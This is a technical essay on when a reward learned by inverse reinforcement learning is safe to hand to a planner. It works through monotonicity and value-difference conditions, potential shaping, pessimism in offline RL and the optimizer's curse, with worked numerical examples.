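# When a reward learned from demonstrations is safe to plan with

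## Rewards, policies and learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of an expert's behaviour. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and an agent does well when its total score is high. Inverse reinforcement learning suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example, since it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another.

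An engineer can estimate a reward from recorded demonstrations and give it to a planner, an algorithm that searches for the behaviour with the highest total reward. The estimate will contain errors, so the planner may choose a behaviour that does poorly under the expert's true reward. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) proved a bound on how poorly it can do if the learned reward never exceeds the true reward and gives at least one near-optimal behaviour almost the correct value.

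### Decision processes, policies and values

An episodic Markov decision process runs for a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. At each step the process is in one of $S$ states and the agent takes one of $A$ actions. The process then moves to a next state at random. It is called Markov because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the step, the current state and the action. A reward function $r$ assigns a number $r_h(s,a)$, here between −1 and 1, to action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

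The running example is a delivery robot that takes two steps. It has three states (depot, road, alley) and two actions (careful, quick). It starts at the depot. The careful action takes it to the road. The quick action takes it to the alley, except that one time in five the gate is shut and it ends up on the road. Only the second step earns a reward.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | True reward |
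|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | depot | careful | road | 0 |
| 1 | depot | quick | alley (0.8) or road (0.2) | 0 |
| 2 | road | careful | end | 0.8 |
| 2 | road | quick | end | 0.5 |
| 2 | alley | careful | end | 0.4 |
| 2 | alley | quick | end | 0 |

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Its value is the total reward it collects on average. From state $s$ at step $h$ the value is

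$$V_h^\pi(s;r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'}(s_{h'},a_{h'})\;\Big|\;s_h=s\Big],$$

and the value of the whole policy is $V_1^\pi(s_1;r)$, counted from the starting state $s_1$. The reward function appears in the notation for a reason. The same policy has one value under the true reward $r$ and usually another under the learned reward $\hat r$, and much of what follows turns on keeping the two apart.

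There is a second way to compute a value. Write $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ for the visit frequency, the probability that a robot following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. As Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, set out, the value is then a weighted sum of rewards:

$$V_1^\pi(s_1;r)=\sum_{h,s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

The policy that is quick at the depot and careful afterwards visits the alley with frequency 0.8 and the road with frequency 0.2, so its value is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48.

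An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value, written $V_1^\star(s_1;r)$. A planner that knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can find one by working backwards. At step 2, the careful action is better than the quick one in both places, so the road is worth 0.8 and the alley 0.4. At step 1, the quick action leads to an average value of 0.48 and the careful action to 0.8. Taking the careful action at both steps is optimal, with value 0.8.

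The suboptimality of a policy $\pi$ is the best achievable value minus the value of $\pi$, $V_1^\star(s_1;r)-V_1^\pi(s_1;r)$, with both terms under the true reward. The short-cut policy has suboptimality 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. A policy is near-optimal if its suboptimality is at most a small stated tolerance. If a robot is careful at the depot nine times in ten and always careful afterwards, its policy has value 0.768 and suboptimality 0.032, so it is near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01.

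Papers differ on what makes a policy optimal. Zhao and colleagues require it to act optimally from every state at every step, including states it never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that its value from the start be the highest possible. Demonstrations don't show what the expert would do in states it never visits, so the stricter definition requires information that demonstrations alone don't contain.

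### Inferring a reward, or copying the actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which involves no reward. The learner fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. When the policy runs, one wrong action can lead to a state absent from the recordings, where the policy has had no training and is more likely to err again.

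Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate the classical bound of Ross and colleagues (2011) on this effect. If the policy errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow like $H^2\epsilon$. If training instead uses the states that the learned policy visits, with the expert labelling the right action in each, the growth falls to $H\epsilon$. For $H=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants, this reduces the expected number of mistakes from 10 to 0.1. The second method requires an expert who is available to answer queries during training.

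The quadratic bound does not show that copying works badly in general, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. According to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that with discrete states and actions, changing only the training loss may remove the harmful dependence on the horizon. For continuous control, however, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that no change to the learning procedure avoids errors that compound exponentially.

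Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour, then computes a policy from that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares this with copying the expert directly, using the task of crossing a city quickly. A policy that copies the expert may have learned to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never used. A learned reward might instead assign higher value to roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which helps on any street. A reward also allows for differences between expert and learner, because the best policy for a human driver may not be the best one for a machine with other capabilities.

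As Gammelli and colleagues describe, most algorithms of this kind alternate between adjusting the reward to better explain the demonstrations and adjusting a policy to do well under the current reward, until neither changes much. This produces both a reward and a policy, but a good policy is weak evidence about the reward. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, noted that earlier studies had mainly measured the agents trained alongside the reward. When they used finished rewards to train new policies from random starting points, they found failures. Giving a finished reward to a planner is much the same as using it to train a new policy.

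The usual assumption is that the expert's policy is optimal under the true reward. Real demonstrators fall short of this, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the data often come from several people of differing skill. A basic difficulty remains even with a perfect expert.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

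If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is thus consistent with every possible set of demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this kind of degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal, as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning. A reward that is the same constant everywhere has the same defect, and Kim and colleagues observe that it can remain a solution even when a method combines constraints from many demonstrators. More data of the same sort does not help, because the reward stays unidentified even under perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

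A planner given the zero reward may return any policy. In the example, it may return the policy of being quick at both steps, whose true value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and whose suboptimality is 0.7, the worst possible. So a learned reward that makes the expert optimal does not by itself guarantee anything about the policy a planner will compute from it. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for picking the reward that best separates the expert's policy from others. Later theorists have often aimed to find the full set of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

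### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Choose any function $\varphi_h(s)$ of the step and state, called a potential, with $\varphi_{H+1}=0$ after the last step. Now change the reward by adding the potential of the current state and subtracting the expected potential of the next one:

$$r'_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\varphi_h(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,\,a_h=a\big].$$

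The effect on values follows directly from the definitions. Add up the changes along an episode and take the average. The potential of the state reached at step 2 enters once with a minus sign, in the reward for step 1, and once with a plus sign, in the reward for step 2, and the two cancel. The same happens at every later step. Only the first term remains, so

$$V_1^\pi(s_1;r')=V_1^\pi(s_1;r)+\varphi_1(s_1)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

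Every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies, the optimal policies and every suboptimality stay as they were.

In the robot's case, let the potential be 0.1 at the depot at step 1, 0.5 in the alley at step 2, and zero elsewhere. The careful action at the depot now earns 0.1 and the quick one earns 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3, while both actions in the alley earn 0.5 more than before. The expected total reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9 for the always-careful policy, and from 0.48 to −0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.58 for the short-cut policy. A planner would still make the same choices, even though individual entries of the table have changed by as much as 0.5.

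Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced the idea to speed up learning without changing what an agent ends up doing. They also proved conversely that, without further assumptions about the process, any transformation other than shaping and multiplication by a positive constant may make the resulting policy suboptimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the corresponding calculation for processes that never end and discount later rewards. Their sign convention is the opposite of the one used here, so their potential lowers each value instead of raising it. They also show that no number of demonstrations from an optimal expert can distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

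Doubling the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it doubles every policy's suboptimality, so a loss of 0.05 means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

### Offline data, online interaction and coverage

How much a learner can find out about the reward and the transitions depends on how it gets its data. In the offline setting, it receives a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Zhao and colleagues model this dataset as episodes recorded from some policy, not necessarily the expert's. Each recorded state comes with expert feedback, which is either an action the expert would take there or a yes or no on whether the expert uses the recorded action. When the expert also generated the episodes, the recorded actions serve as the feedback.

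In the online setting, the learner acts in the environment, sees where its actions lead, and receives the expert's feedback along the way, so it can explore whatever it is unsure of. Such exploration is often not possible. Lazzati and colleagues mention helicopter control and driving, where exploratory actions could wreck the machine or injure someone.

Coverage describes how well a dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy visits. The same dataset can cover one policy fully and another hardly at all. A hundred episodes from the always-careful robot cover the always-careful policy perfectly, but the robot never enters the alley or takes the quick action, so the episodes provide no information about the short-cut policy. If the recorded robot had tried the short cut one time in ten, about eight of the hundred episodes would pass through the alley. That coverage is thin,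 but it is enough to learn roughly where the quick action leads.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A learned reward can have zero average error over the data and still lead a planner to a poor policy. Suppose the learned reward agrees with the true one everywhere except for the quick action in the alley, where it is 1 instead of 0. Its error is zero on the expert's recordings, which do not include that action. A planner that knows the transitions computes a learned value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the policy of being quick at the depot and in the alley, and careful if it lands on the road. The planner returns this policy because the careful policy's value is only 0.8. The returned policy has a true value of 0.16, so its suboptimality is 0.64.

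A learner with full knowledge of the transitions could have rejected this reward beforehand, because the expert's policy is not optimal under it. The expert's recordings alone are not enough to rule it out. If the learner assumes that the quick action at the depot always leads to the road, the careful policy ties for the highest value from the start, and the faulty reward fits the demonstrations.

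Averaging the error over the whole table instead of the recordings is no better a guide to the loss. The mean error over the six entries is about 0.17. If we added a thousand side streets with zero reward, and the learned reward were exact on all of them, the mean error would fall almost to zero but the loss would still be 0.64.

The weighted-sum formula for values explains why. Subtracting the true value of a policy from its learned value gives

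$$V_1^\pi(s_1;\hat r)-V_1^\pi(s_1;r)=\sum_{h,s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\,\big(\hat r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,a)\big),$$

so what counts is the error at the states and actions that the policy itself visits. An average over a dataset uses the visit frequencies of whoever collected the data. The planner picks its policy after the learned reward is fixed, and it picks the one that scores highest, which favours policies that pass through entries where the reward is too generous.

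Gammelli and colleagues make the same observation about learned models of an environment's dynamics, that an optimiser exploits inaccuracies which lead the model to predict high performance that is not achieved in practice. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides experimental support for rewards. It tested imperfect rewards across a wide range of environments and found that optimising them past a critical point often lowered performance on the true objective.

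## Two conditions that make a learned reward safe to plan with

Zhao and colleagues set two conditions, one on the value of a single good policy and one on the sign of the errors. They set no condition on the average error, because a small average error guarantees little.

### The proposition

Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned reward in the same environment. Proposition 3.3 of the paper assumes two things:

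(a) Some policy $\pi$ has suboptimality at most $\bar\epsilon$ under the true reward, and the value difference between $r$ and $\hat r$ on $\pi$ is at most $\epsilon$.

(b) The learned reward satisfies monotonicity: $\hat r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)$ for every step, state and action.

Suppose the planner returns a policy $\hat\pi$ whose learned value is within $\epsilon'$ of the highest learned value. Then

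$$V_1^\star(s_1;r)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1;r)\;\le\;\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\epsilon$ measures how good the reference policy $\pi$ is, and is zero if $\pi$ is optimal. The number $\epsilon$ measures how accurately the learned reward values that policy, and $\epsilon'$ measures how far the planner fell short of its own goal. All values use the environment's actual transition probabilities. The result still applies to a planner that has only an estimate of these probabilities, but any learned value it loses by using the estimate counts towards $\epsilon'$.

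The value difference compares the two rewards while the agent follows $\pi$:

$$d^\pi(r,\hat r)=\sup_{h\in[H]}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\big|V_h^\pi(s_h;r)-V_h^\pi(s_h;\hat r)\big|.$$

At each step $h$, take the states that $\pi$ reaches at that step, compute how far apart the two rewards put the value of continuing with $\pi$, and average over those states. The value difference is the largest of these averages. (The paper also writes $d$ for visit frequencies. Those have a state and an action as arguments, whereas the value difference has two rewards.)

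The delivery robot's shaped reward added 0.1 to the total value of every policy and 0.5 to both actions in the alley. For the short-cut policy, the gap at the start is 0.1. At step 2 the robot is in the alley with probability 0.8, where the gap is 0.5, and otherwise on the road, where there is no gap, so the average gap is 0.4. The value difference is the larger of the two averages, 0.4. The always-careful policy never enters the alley, so its value difference is 0.1.

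The later steps matter because errors can cancel. If a learned reward is 0.3 too high at step 1 and 0.3 too low at step 2, the value from the start is exactly right, but the value from step 2 is not. Under monotonicity no such cancellation can occur. Every error then has the same sign, and the gap at step $h$ is the expected sum of the errors from step $h$ to the end, which is largest at $h=1$. It follows from the definitions that whenever (b) holds,

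$$d^\pi(r,\hat r)=V_1^\pi(s_1;r)-V_1^\pi(s_1;\hat r),$$

which is simply the amount by which the learned reward undervalues $\pi$ from the start.

### A proof in four steps

Write $V^\pi(r)$ for $V_1^\pi(s_1;r)$. Adding and subtracting three terms splits the suboptimality of the planned policy into four brackets:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^\star(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)=\;&\big[V^\star(r)-V^{\pi}(r)\big]+\big[V^{\pi}(r)-V^{\pi}(\hat r)\big]\\
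&+\big[V^{\pi}(\hat r)-V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\big]+\big[V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

1. The first bracket is the suboptimality of the reference policy, which is at most $\bar\epsilon$ by (a).
2. The second is the amount by which the learned reward undervalues the reference policy. It is at most the value difference, hence at most $\epsilon$.
3. The third compares two policies under the learned reward. No policy has a learned value more than $\epsilon'$ above that of $\hat\pi$, so this bracket is at most $\epsilon'$.
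4. The fourth is the amount by which the learned reward overvalues the planned policy. It equals the sum of $\hat r_h(s,a)-r_h(s,a)$ over all entries, weighted by how often $\hat\pi$ visits them. By (b) every term is zero or negative, so the bracket is at most 0.

The total is $\epsilon+\epsilon'+\bar\epsilon$, which is smaller than the published bound of $\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon$. This direct derivation also repairs a small gap in the proof by Zhao and colleagues. Their proof ends by showing that the distance between the planned policy and the reference policy is at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'+2\bar\epsilon$. The proposition concerns the planned policy's distance from the optimum, and bounding that from their last line adds another $\bar\epsilon$. The proposition is still true as stated, because the direct derivation gives a stronger bound.

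The robot's policy of being careful at the depot nine times in ten has suboptimality 0.032. Suppose a monotone learned reward undervalues this policy by 0.05, and the planner stops within 0.01 of the highest learned value. The planned policy then has suboptimality at most 0.092. The published constant would give a bound of 0.124.

The constant cannot be made smaller in general. One example is a one-step problem with three actions, whose true rewards are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.63 and whose learned rewards are −1, 0.65 and 0.63. The learned reward is monotone. The second action is the reference, with suboptimality 0.05 and value difference 0.1. A planner with tolerance 0.02 may return the third action, which loses 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.17.

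### How little the proof uses

The two conditions are stronger than the argument requires. The value difference in condition (a) appears only in the second bracket and only at the start state, so gaps at later steps don't matter. It needs to be limited in only one direction, because if the learned reward overvalues the reference policy, the bracket becomes negative and the bound improves.

Condition (b) matters only for the policy $\hat\pi$ that the planner returns, whose learned value must not exceed its true value. An overestimate at an entry that $\hat\pi$ never visits is irrelevant, and an underestimate elsewhere on its path can offset an overestimate at an entry it does visit. Monotonicity is required at every entry because nobody knows $\hat\pi$ before planning, and the planner favors policies with inflated values. A condition on the whole table holds for any policy the planner might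 return.

Brackets two to four also show that the planned policy is at most $\epsilon+\epsilon'$ worse than any policy that the learned reward undervalues by at most $\epsilon$. That policy need not be good. Its quality matters only when the comparison is with the optimum. Since every policy can serve as the reference, the best choice gives

$$V^\star(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)\;\le\;\epsilon'+\min_{\pi}\Big\{\big[V^\star(r)-V^\pi(r)\big]+\big[V^\pi(r)-V^\pi(\hat r)\big]\Big\}.$$

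The bound holds even if we don't know which policy attains the minimum. It might be the optimal policy, or a slightly worse one whose value the learned reward estimates more accurately. The expert's policy is the natural candidate, because the recordings contain the states and actions it visits. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) proved a more general inequality of this kind, for any objective used in place of another.

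### A one-step example

In a single decision among three actions, a learner has a raw estimate of each action's reward and an uncertainty at least as large as that estimate's error. The learner has almost no information about the third action. Each action's penalised score is its raw estimate minus its uncertainty.

| Action | True reward | Raw estimate | Uncertainty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
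| first | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| second | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| third | −1 | 0.9 | 2 | −1.1 |

A planner that uses the raw estimates takes the third action and loses 1.8, the largest loss possible here. The raw estimate of the best action is off by only 0.02, but the third action's estimate is higher.

With the penalised scores, the planner takes the first action and loses nothing. All three scores are at or below the true rewards, so (b) holds. The value difference on the first action is 0.8 − 0.73 = 0.07, so the proposition guarantees a loss of at most 0.07. The score of −1.1 is outside the permitted range of rewards, but raising it to −1 would preserve monotonicity and not change the plan.

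A learner that doesn't know the true rewards cannot compute the 0.07, but it can compute a bound. The raw estimate is at most one uncertainty below the truth, and the penalty subtracts one more, so the penalised score is at most two uncertainties too low. For the first action, this bound is 0.1.

Pessimism can make the planner choose a worse action when the learner is unsure about the best one. Suppose the uncertainty of the first action is 0.4 instead of 0.05. Its penalised score falls to 0.38, so the planner takes the second action, which scores 0.45, and the loss is 0.3. The learned reward is still monotone, and with the first action as reference the bound is 0.8 − 0.38 = 0.42. Using the second action as reference lowers the bound to 0.35, because that action is 0.3 worse than the optimum and the learned reward undervalues it by 0.05.

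This loss comes from poor information about a good action. The large uncertainty about the third action adds no loss in either case, and it could be larger without affecting the plan. A learner that meets the two conditions can remain uncertain about bad actions, as long as its penalties reflect that uncertainty.

### Dropping one condition at a time

Without (b), the learned reward can be perfect on the optimal policy and still lead to an almost maximal loss. If the learned rewards in the example are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the first action is optimal and its value difference is zero, so every tolerance in the proposition is zero. But the planner takes the third action and loses 1.8.

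The loss grows with the horizon. Suppose the first decision puts the agent on one of two tracks for all $H$ steps. The good track earns 0.99 at every step and the bad track earns −1. If the learned reward is exact on the good track but gives 1 at each step of the bad one, the planner chooses the bad track. It loses $1.99H$, and the maximum possible loss is $2H$ when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

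Without (a), monotonicity is easy to achieve and may be useless. A learned reward of −1 everywhere never exceeds the true reward, whatever the true reward is, but it gives every policy the same value, so the planner may return any of them. In the example, the planner may take the third action and lose 1.8. This is consistent with the proposition, because the value difference on the first action is also 1.8, so the guarantee allows a loss that large.

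A learned reward equal to the true reward minus 1 gives −0.2, −0.5 and −2 in the example. It is also monotone and undervalues the first action by 1, but the planner still chooses correctly because subtracting the same amount from every entry preserves the ranking. The bound of 1 is too cautious in this case. Buckman and colleagues similarly say that turning estimates into lower bounds by subtracting a large constant from the value of every policy "would achieve nothing". The choice stays the same, and the part of the bound that measures undervaluation rises by the constant. A useful penalty has to be small where the data are good and large where they are poor.

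### Whether monotonicity is necessary

Zhao and colleagues write that "monotonicity is necessary in order for (3.3) to hold", where (3.3) is the bound in their proposition. This is right in the sense that the proposition fails without (b), as the example with a loss of 1.8 and zero value difference shows. But a learned reward that breaks (b) doesn't always break the bound, since at least three kinds of overestimate do no harm.

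One is a constant upward shift. Adding 0.1 to each true reward in the example gives 0.9, 0.6 and −0.9. Every entry violates (b), but the planner still takes the first action.

Potential shaping also preserves the order of policies. The robot's shaped reward exceeds the true one in the alley by 0.5, but it raises the value of every policy by the same 0.1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in a process with a last step, whatever remains of the potential after that step must not depend on the actions. A potential of zero there is enough. Without this condition, in a one-step problem where each action leads to its own end state, a potential on the end states could produce any reward table, including one that gives the third action 0.9.

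Monotonicity rules out much harmless shaping. If the potential at the start is zero, shaping leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The changes to the rewards must then average to zero along any policy's path, so if shaping lowers one reward on the path, it must raise another.

The remaining case is an overestimate that is too small to change the plan. Suppose the learned reward for the quick action in the alley is 0.75, where the true reward is 0, and the learned reward is exact elsewhere. The policy of being quick at the depot and in the alley, and careful on the road, then has learned value 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. The careful policy still has 0.8, so the planner returns it. The overestimate would have to exceed 0.8 to change the plan. Similarly, in the three-action example, any penalty above 0.17 on the third action would have brought its score below the first action's 0.73.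 The learner had no way to determine this threshold in advance, so the rest of the penalty serves as a safety margin.

An exact identity covers all these cases. Let $o(\pi)=V^\pi(\hat r)-V^\pi(r)$ be the overvaluation of a policy, which is negative if the learned reward undervalues it. Rearranging the last three brackets of the proof gives, for any reference policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)=\big[V^{\pi}(\hat r)-V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\big]+\big[o(\hat\pi)-o(\pi)\big].$$

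The first bracket on the right is at most $\epsilon'$, and the rest is the overvaluation of the planned policy minus that of the reference policy. A constant shift or a shaping potential changes both overvaluations by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. The guarantee holds for $\hat r$ even if only a shifted or shaped version of it meets (a) and (b), because the planner ranks policies identically under both rewards.

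The identity also implies that, once (a) holds, the loss can exceed the bound only if the learned reward overestimates the value of the planned policy. Most overestimates may not cause such a loss.

### The comparison with offline bandits

Zhao and colleagues compare the role of monotonicity to that of pessimism in learning from a fixed dataset. They also call pessimism necessary, citing Jin, Yang and Wang (2020). *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* proves that a pessimistic method is nearly as good as any method can be in the worst case, for decision processes with a certain linear structure. This is a strong reason to use pessimism, but it does not rule out other methods doing equally well.

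In the simplest setting some do. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied bandits, one-step problems in which a learner picks one of $k$ actions after seeing a fixed record of past trials. They considered rules that choose the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average recorded reward of action $i$ and $n_i$ the number of times it appears. A negative $\alpha$ makes the rule pessimistic, a positive one makes it optimistic, and $\alpha=0$ takes the averages at face value. For every $\alpha$ within the usual confidence range, the worst-case loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(k/\delta)/\min_i n_i}$, where $\delta$ is a small failure probability. No rule at all can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. By the worst-case standard, then, pessimism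 isn't necessary in offline bandits.

The worst case is a coarse way to compare the rules, however, because it depends mainly on the least-tried action. Xiao and colleagues also examined what data each rule needs. The pessimistic rule does well if the record contains many trials of at least one good action. The optimistic rule needs many trials of every action worse than some good one, so that it can rule those actions out. If the record covers only bad actions, the pessimistic rule picks one of them and the optimistic rule does better. In simulations with 100 actions, they found cases where the pessimistic rule did better and cases where the optimistic rule did.

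They also compared the two rules' loss bounds when a random set of $m$ of the $k$ actions has abundant data and the others have a single trial each. The pessimistic rule has the smaller bound with probability at least $1-m!(k-m)!/k!$. With ten actions, five of them well covered, that probability is at least 251/252. With two actions, one of them well covered, the guarantee falls to 1/2, so the advantage depends on there being many possible sets of well-covered actions.

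Expert demonstrations are close to the ideal case for the pessimistic rule because they contain many examples of good actions and few or none of bad ones. The argument for monotonicity in reward learning depends largely on this imbalance, so it would be weaker for a dataset of mostly failures.

### Allowing small overestimates

Exact monotonicity is a demanding condition, but the proof still works if it holds approximately. Suppose $\hat r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)+b$ for every step, state and action, with some $b\ge0$. Only the fourth bracket changes. Each of the $H$ steps now contributes at most $b$, so

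$$V^\star(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)\le\epsilon+\epsilon'+\bar\epsilon+Hb.$$

The same bound follows from subtracting $b$ from every entry of the learned reward, which makes it monotone and leaves the plan unchanged but raises the undervaluation of the reference policy by $Hb$. A planner can actually lose this full extra amount. If the true rewards of two actions are 0.8 and 0.7 at every step, and the learned rewards are 0.8 for both, then $b=0.1$ and a planner that always breaks ties toward the worse action loses 0.1 per step, or $Hb$ in total.

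Over 100 steps, overestimates of 0.001 add at most 0.1 to the loss, and overestimates of 0.01 add at most 1. Total reward over 100 steps can be as high as 100, so the extra loss is never more than a fraction $b$ of that maximum.

The number $b$ must be at least as large as the worst overestimate in the table. An average isn't enough, because the planned policy may visit only the entries where the overestimate is largest. A single bad entry can therefore make $Hb$ useless. When the learned reward gives the robot 1 instead of 0 for the quick action in the alley, $b=1$ and $Hb=2$, although no policy in that example can lose more than 0.7. Weighting each overestimate by how often the planned policy visits that entry gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is closer to the actual loss of 0.64. However, this figure can be computed only after planning and requires knowing the true reward.

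A learner that computes its penalties from data can normally guarantee (b) only with some probability, say $1-\delta$. If (a) holds whenever (b) does, the bound holds with at least that probability. When (b) fails, the loss can be as large as $2H$, so the average loss is at most the bound plus $2H\delta$.

### Closeness on every policy instead

Monotonicity can be dropped entirely if the learned reward is accurate enough everywhere. Suppose the value difference is at most $\epsilon$ on every policy, good or bad. Take an optimal policy as the reference, so that the first bracket of the proof is zero. The second and fourth are each at most $\epsilon$, since both compare the two rewards on a single policy, and the third is still at most $\epsilon'$. Hence

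$$V^\star(r)-V^{\hat\pi}(r)\le 2\epsilon+\epsilon'.$$

If each entry of a learned reward is within $u$ of the true one, the value of every policy is within $Hu$ of its true value, and the loss is at most $2Hu+\epsilon'$. The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose two actions have true rewards 0.8 and 0.7, and the learned reward is 0.75 for both. Every policy's value is then within 0.05 of the truth, but the planner may take the worse action and lose 0.1.

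If closeness on every policy and monotonicity both hold, the fourth bracket vanishes again and the bound is $\epsilon+\epsilon'$. Monotonicity then halves the part of the guarantee that comes from errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues obtain both conditions in the online setting, where the learner can explore.

In the offline setting, value estimates usually can't be close to the truth for every policy, because some policies crash the car and an expert's recordings contain no crashes. In the three-action example, the raw estimates are within 0.1 of the truth on the first two actions but off by 1.9 on the third. They give a bound of 3.8, more than twice the largest possible loss, while the penalised scores give a bound of 0.07.

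A condition on every policy also counts harmless differences as errors. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step changes the value of every policy by 10 over 100 steps, but the plan stays the same. *STARC* (2023) avoids this problem with a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, so a shifted or shaped copy of a reward is at distance zero from the original. Worst-case regret is the most that could be lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. These distances bound it from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

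That is more than a planner needs if it only acts on its top choice. Learned rewards of 0.8, −1 and −1 in the three-action example satisfy (a) and (b) with no error on the best action, and an exact planner loses nothing. Their *STARC* distance from the true reward is still above zero, because they are equal for the second and third actions when the second is much better.

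## Why overestimates do the damage: pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the recorded episodes usually include the rewards, so researchers don't have to infer them from an expert's behaviour. But the episodes cover only some of the states and actions, so the estimated values contain errors that a planner can exploit, just as it exploits errors in a learned reward. Researchers in this field explained why overestimates do more damage than underestimates, and Zhao and colleagues later applied the idea to learned rewards.

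### One bound for every proxy

Suppose someone must choose from a set of options and wants the highest value of an objective $f$, but can compute only a proxy $\hat f$. Let $x^\star$ be the best option under $f$ and $\hat x$ the best under $\hat f$. Theorem 1 of Buckman and colleagues bounds the regret, which is the value lost by choosing $\hat x$:

$$f(x^\star)-f(\hat x)\;\le\;\inf_{x}\Big(\big[f(x^\star)-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x)-\hat f(x)\big]\Big)+\sup_{x}\big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\big).$$

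The infimum is the smallest value over all options, so one good option that the proxy doesn't underrate by much is enough to keep it small. The supremum is the largest value over all options, so it is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much.

The bound is exact whenever the option the proxy ranks highest, $\hat x$, is also the one it overestimates most. Inside the infimum, $f(x)$ cancels, leaving $f(x^\star)-\hat f(x)$, which is smallest at $\hat x$. The infimum therefore equals $f(x^\star)-\hat f(\hat x)$. Adding the overestimate of $\hat x$, which is $\hat f(\hat x)-f(\hat x)$, would give exactly the regret. The theorem instead adds the largest overestimate of any option, which can be greater.

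To show that the bound is tight, Buckman and colleagues use two options worth 0 and 1, both with a proxy value of 1. The bound is 1, and the regret is also 1 if the tie goes to the worthless option. Their printed proof breaks the tie the other way, which gives a regret of 0. Raising the worthless option's proxy value to 1.1 removes the tie. The infimum is then −0.1, the supremum is 1.1, and both the bound and the regret are 1.

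The three-action example behaves the same way. With the raw estimates, the infimum is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and the supremum is 1.9, so the bound is 1.8, which equals the actual loss. With the penalised scores, the infimum is 0.07 and the supremum is −0.05, so the bound is 0.02, while the actual loss is zero.

The theorem applies to learned rewards when the options are policies, $f$ is their true value and $\hat f$ is their learned value. The infimum is then at most $\epsilon+\bar\epsilon$ by condition (a) of Proposition 3.3, and the supremum is at most zero by monotonicity. The theorem assumes that the choice maximises the proxy exactly, so a planner that falls $\epsilon'$ short of the maximum adds $\epsilon'$ to the bound.

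### The optimizer's curse

Overestimates can mislead a planner even if the estimates are right on average. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to be worth less than estimated, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to contain an upward error. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. It would be 1.54 with ten such options and 2.51 with a hundred.

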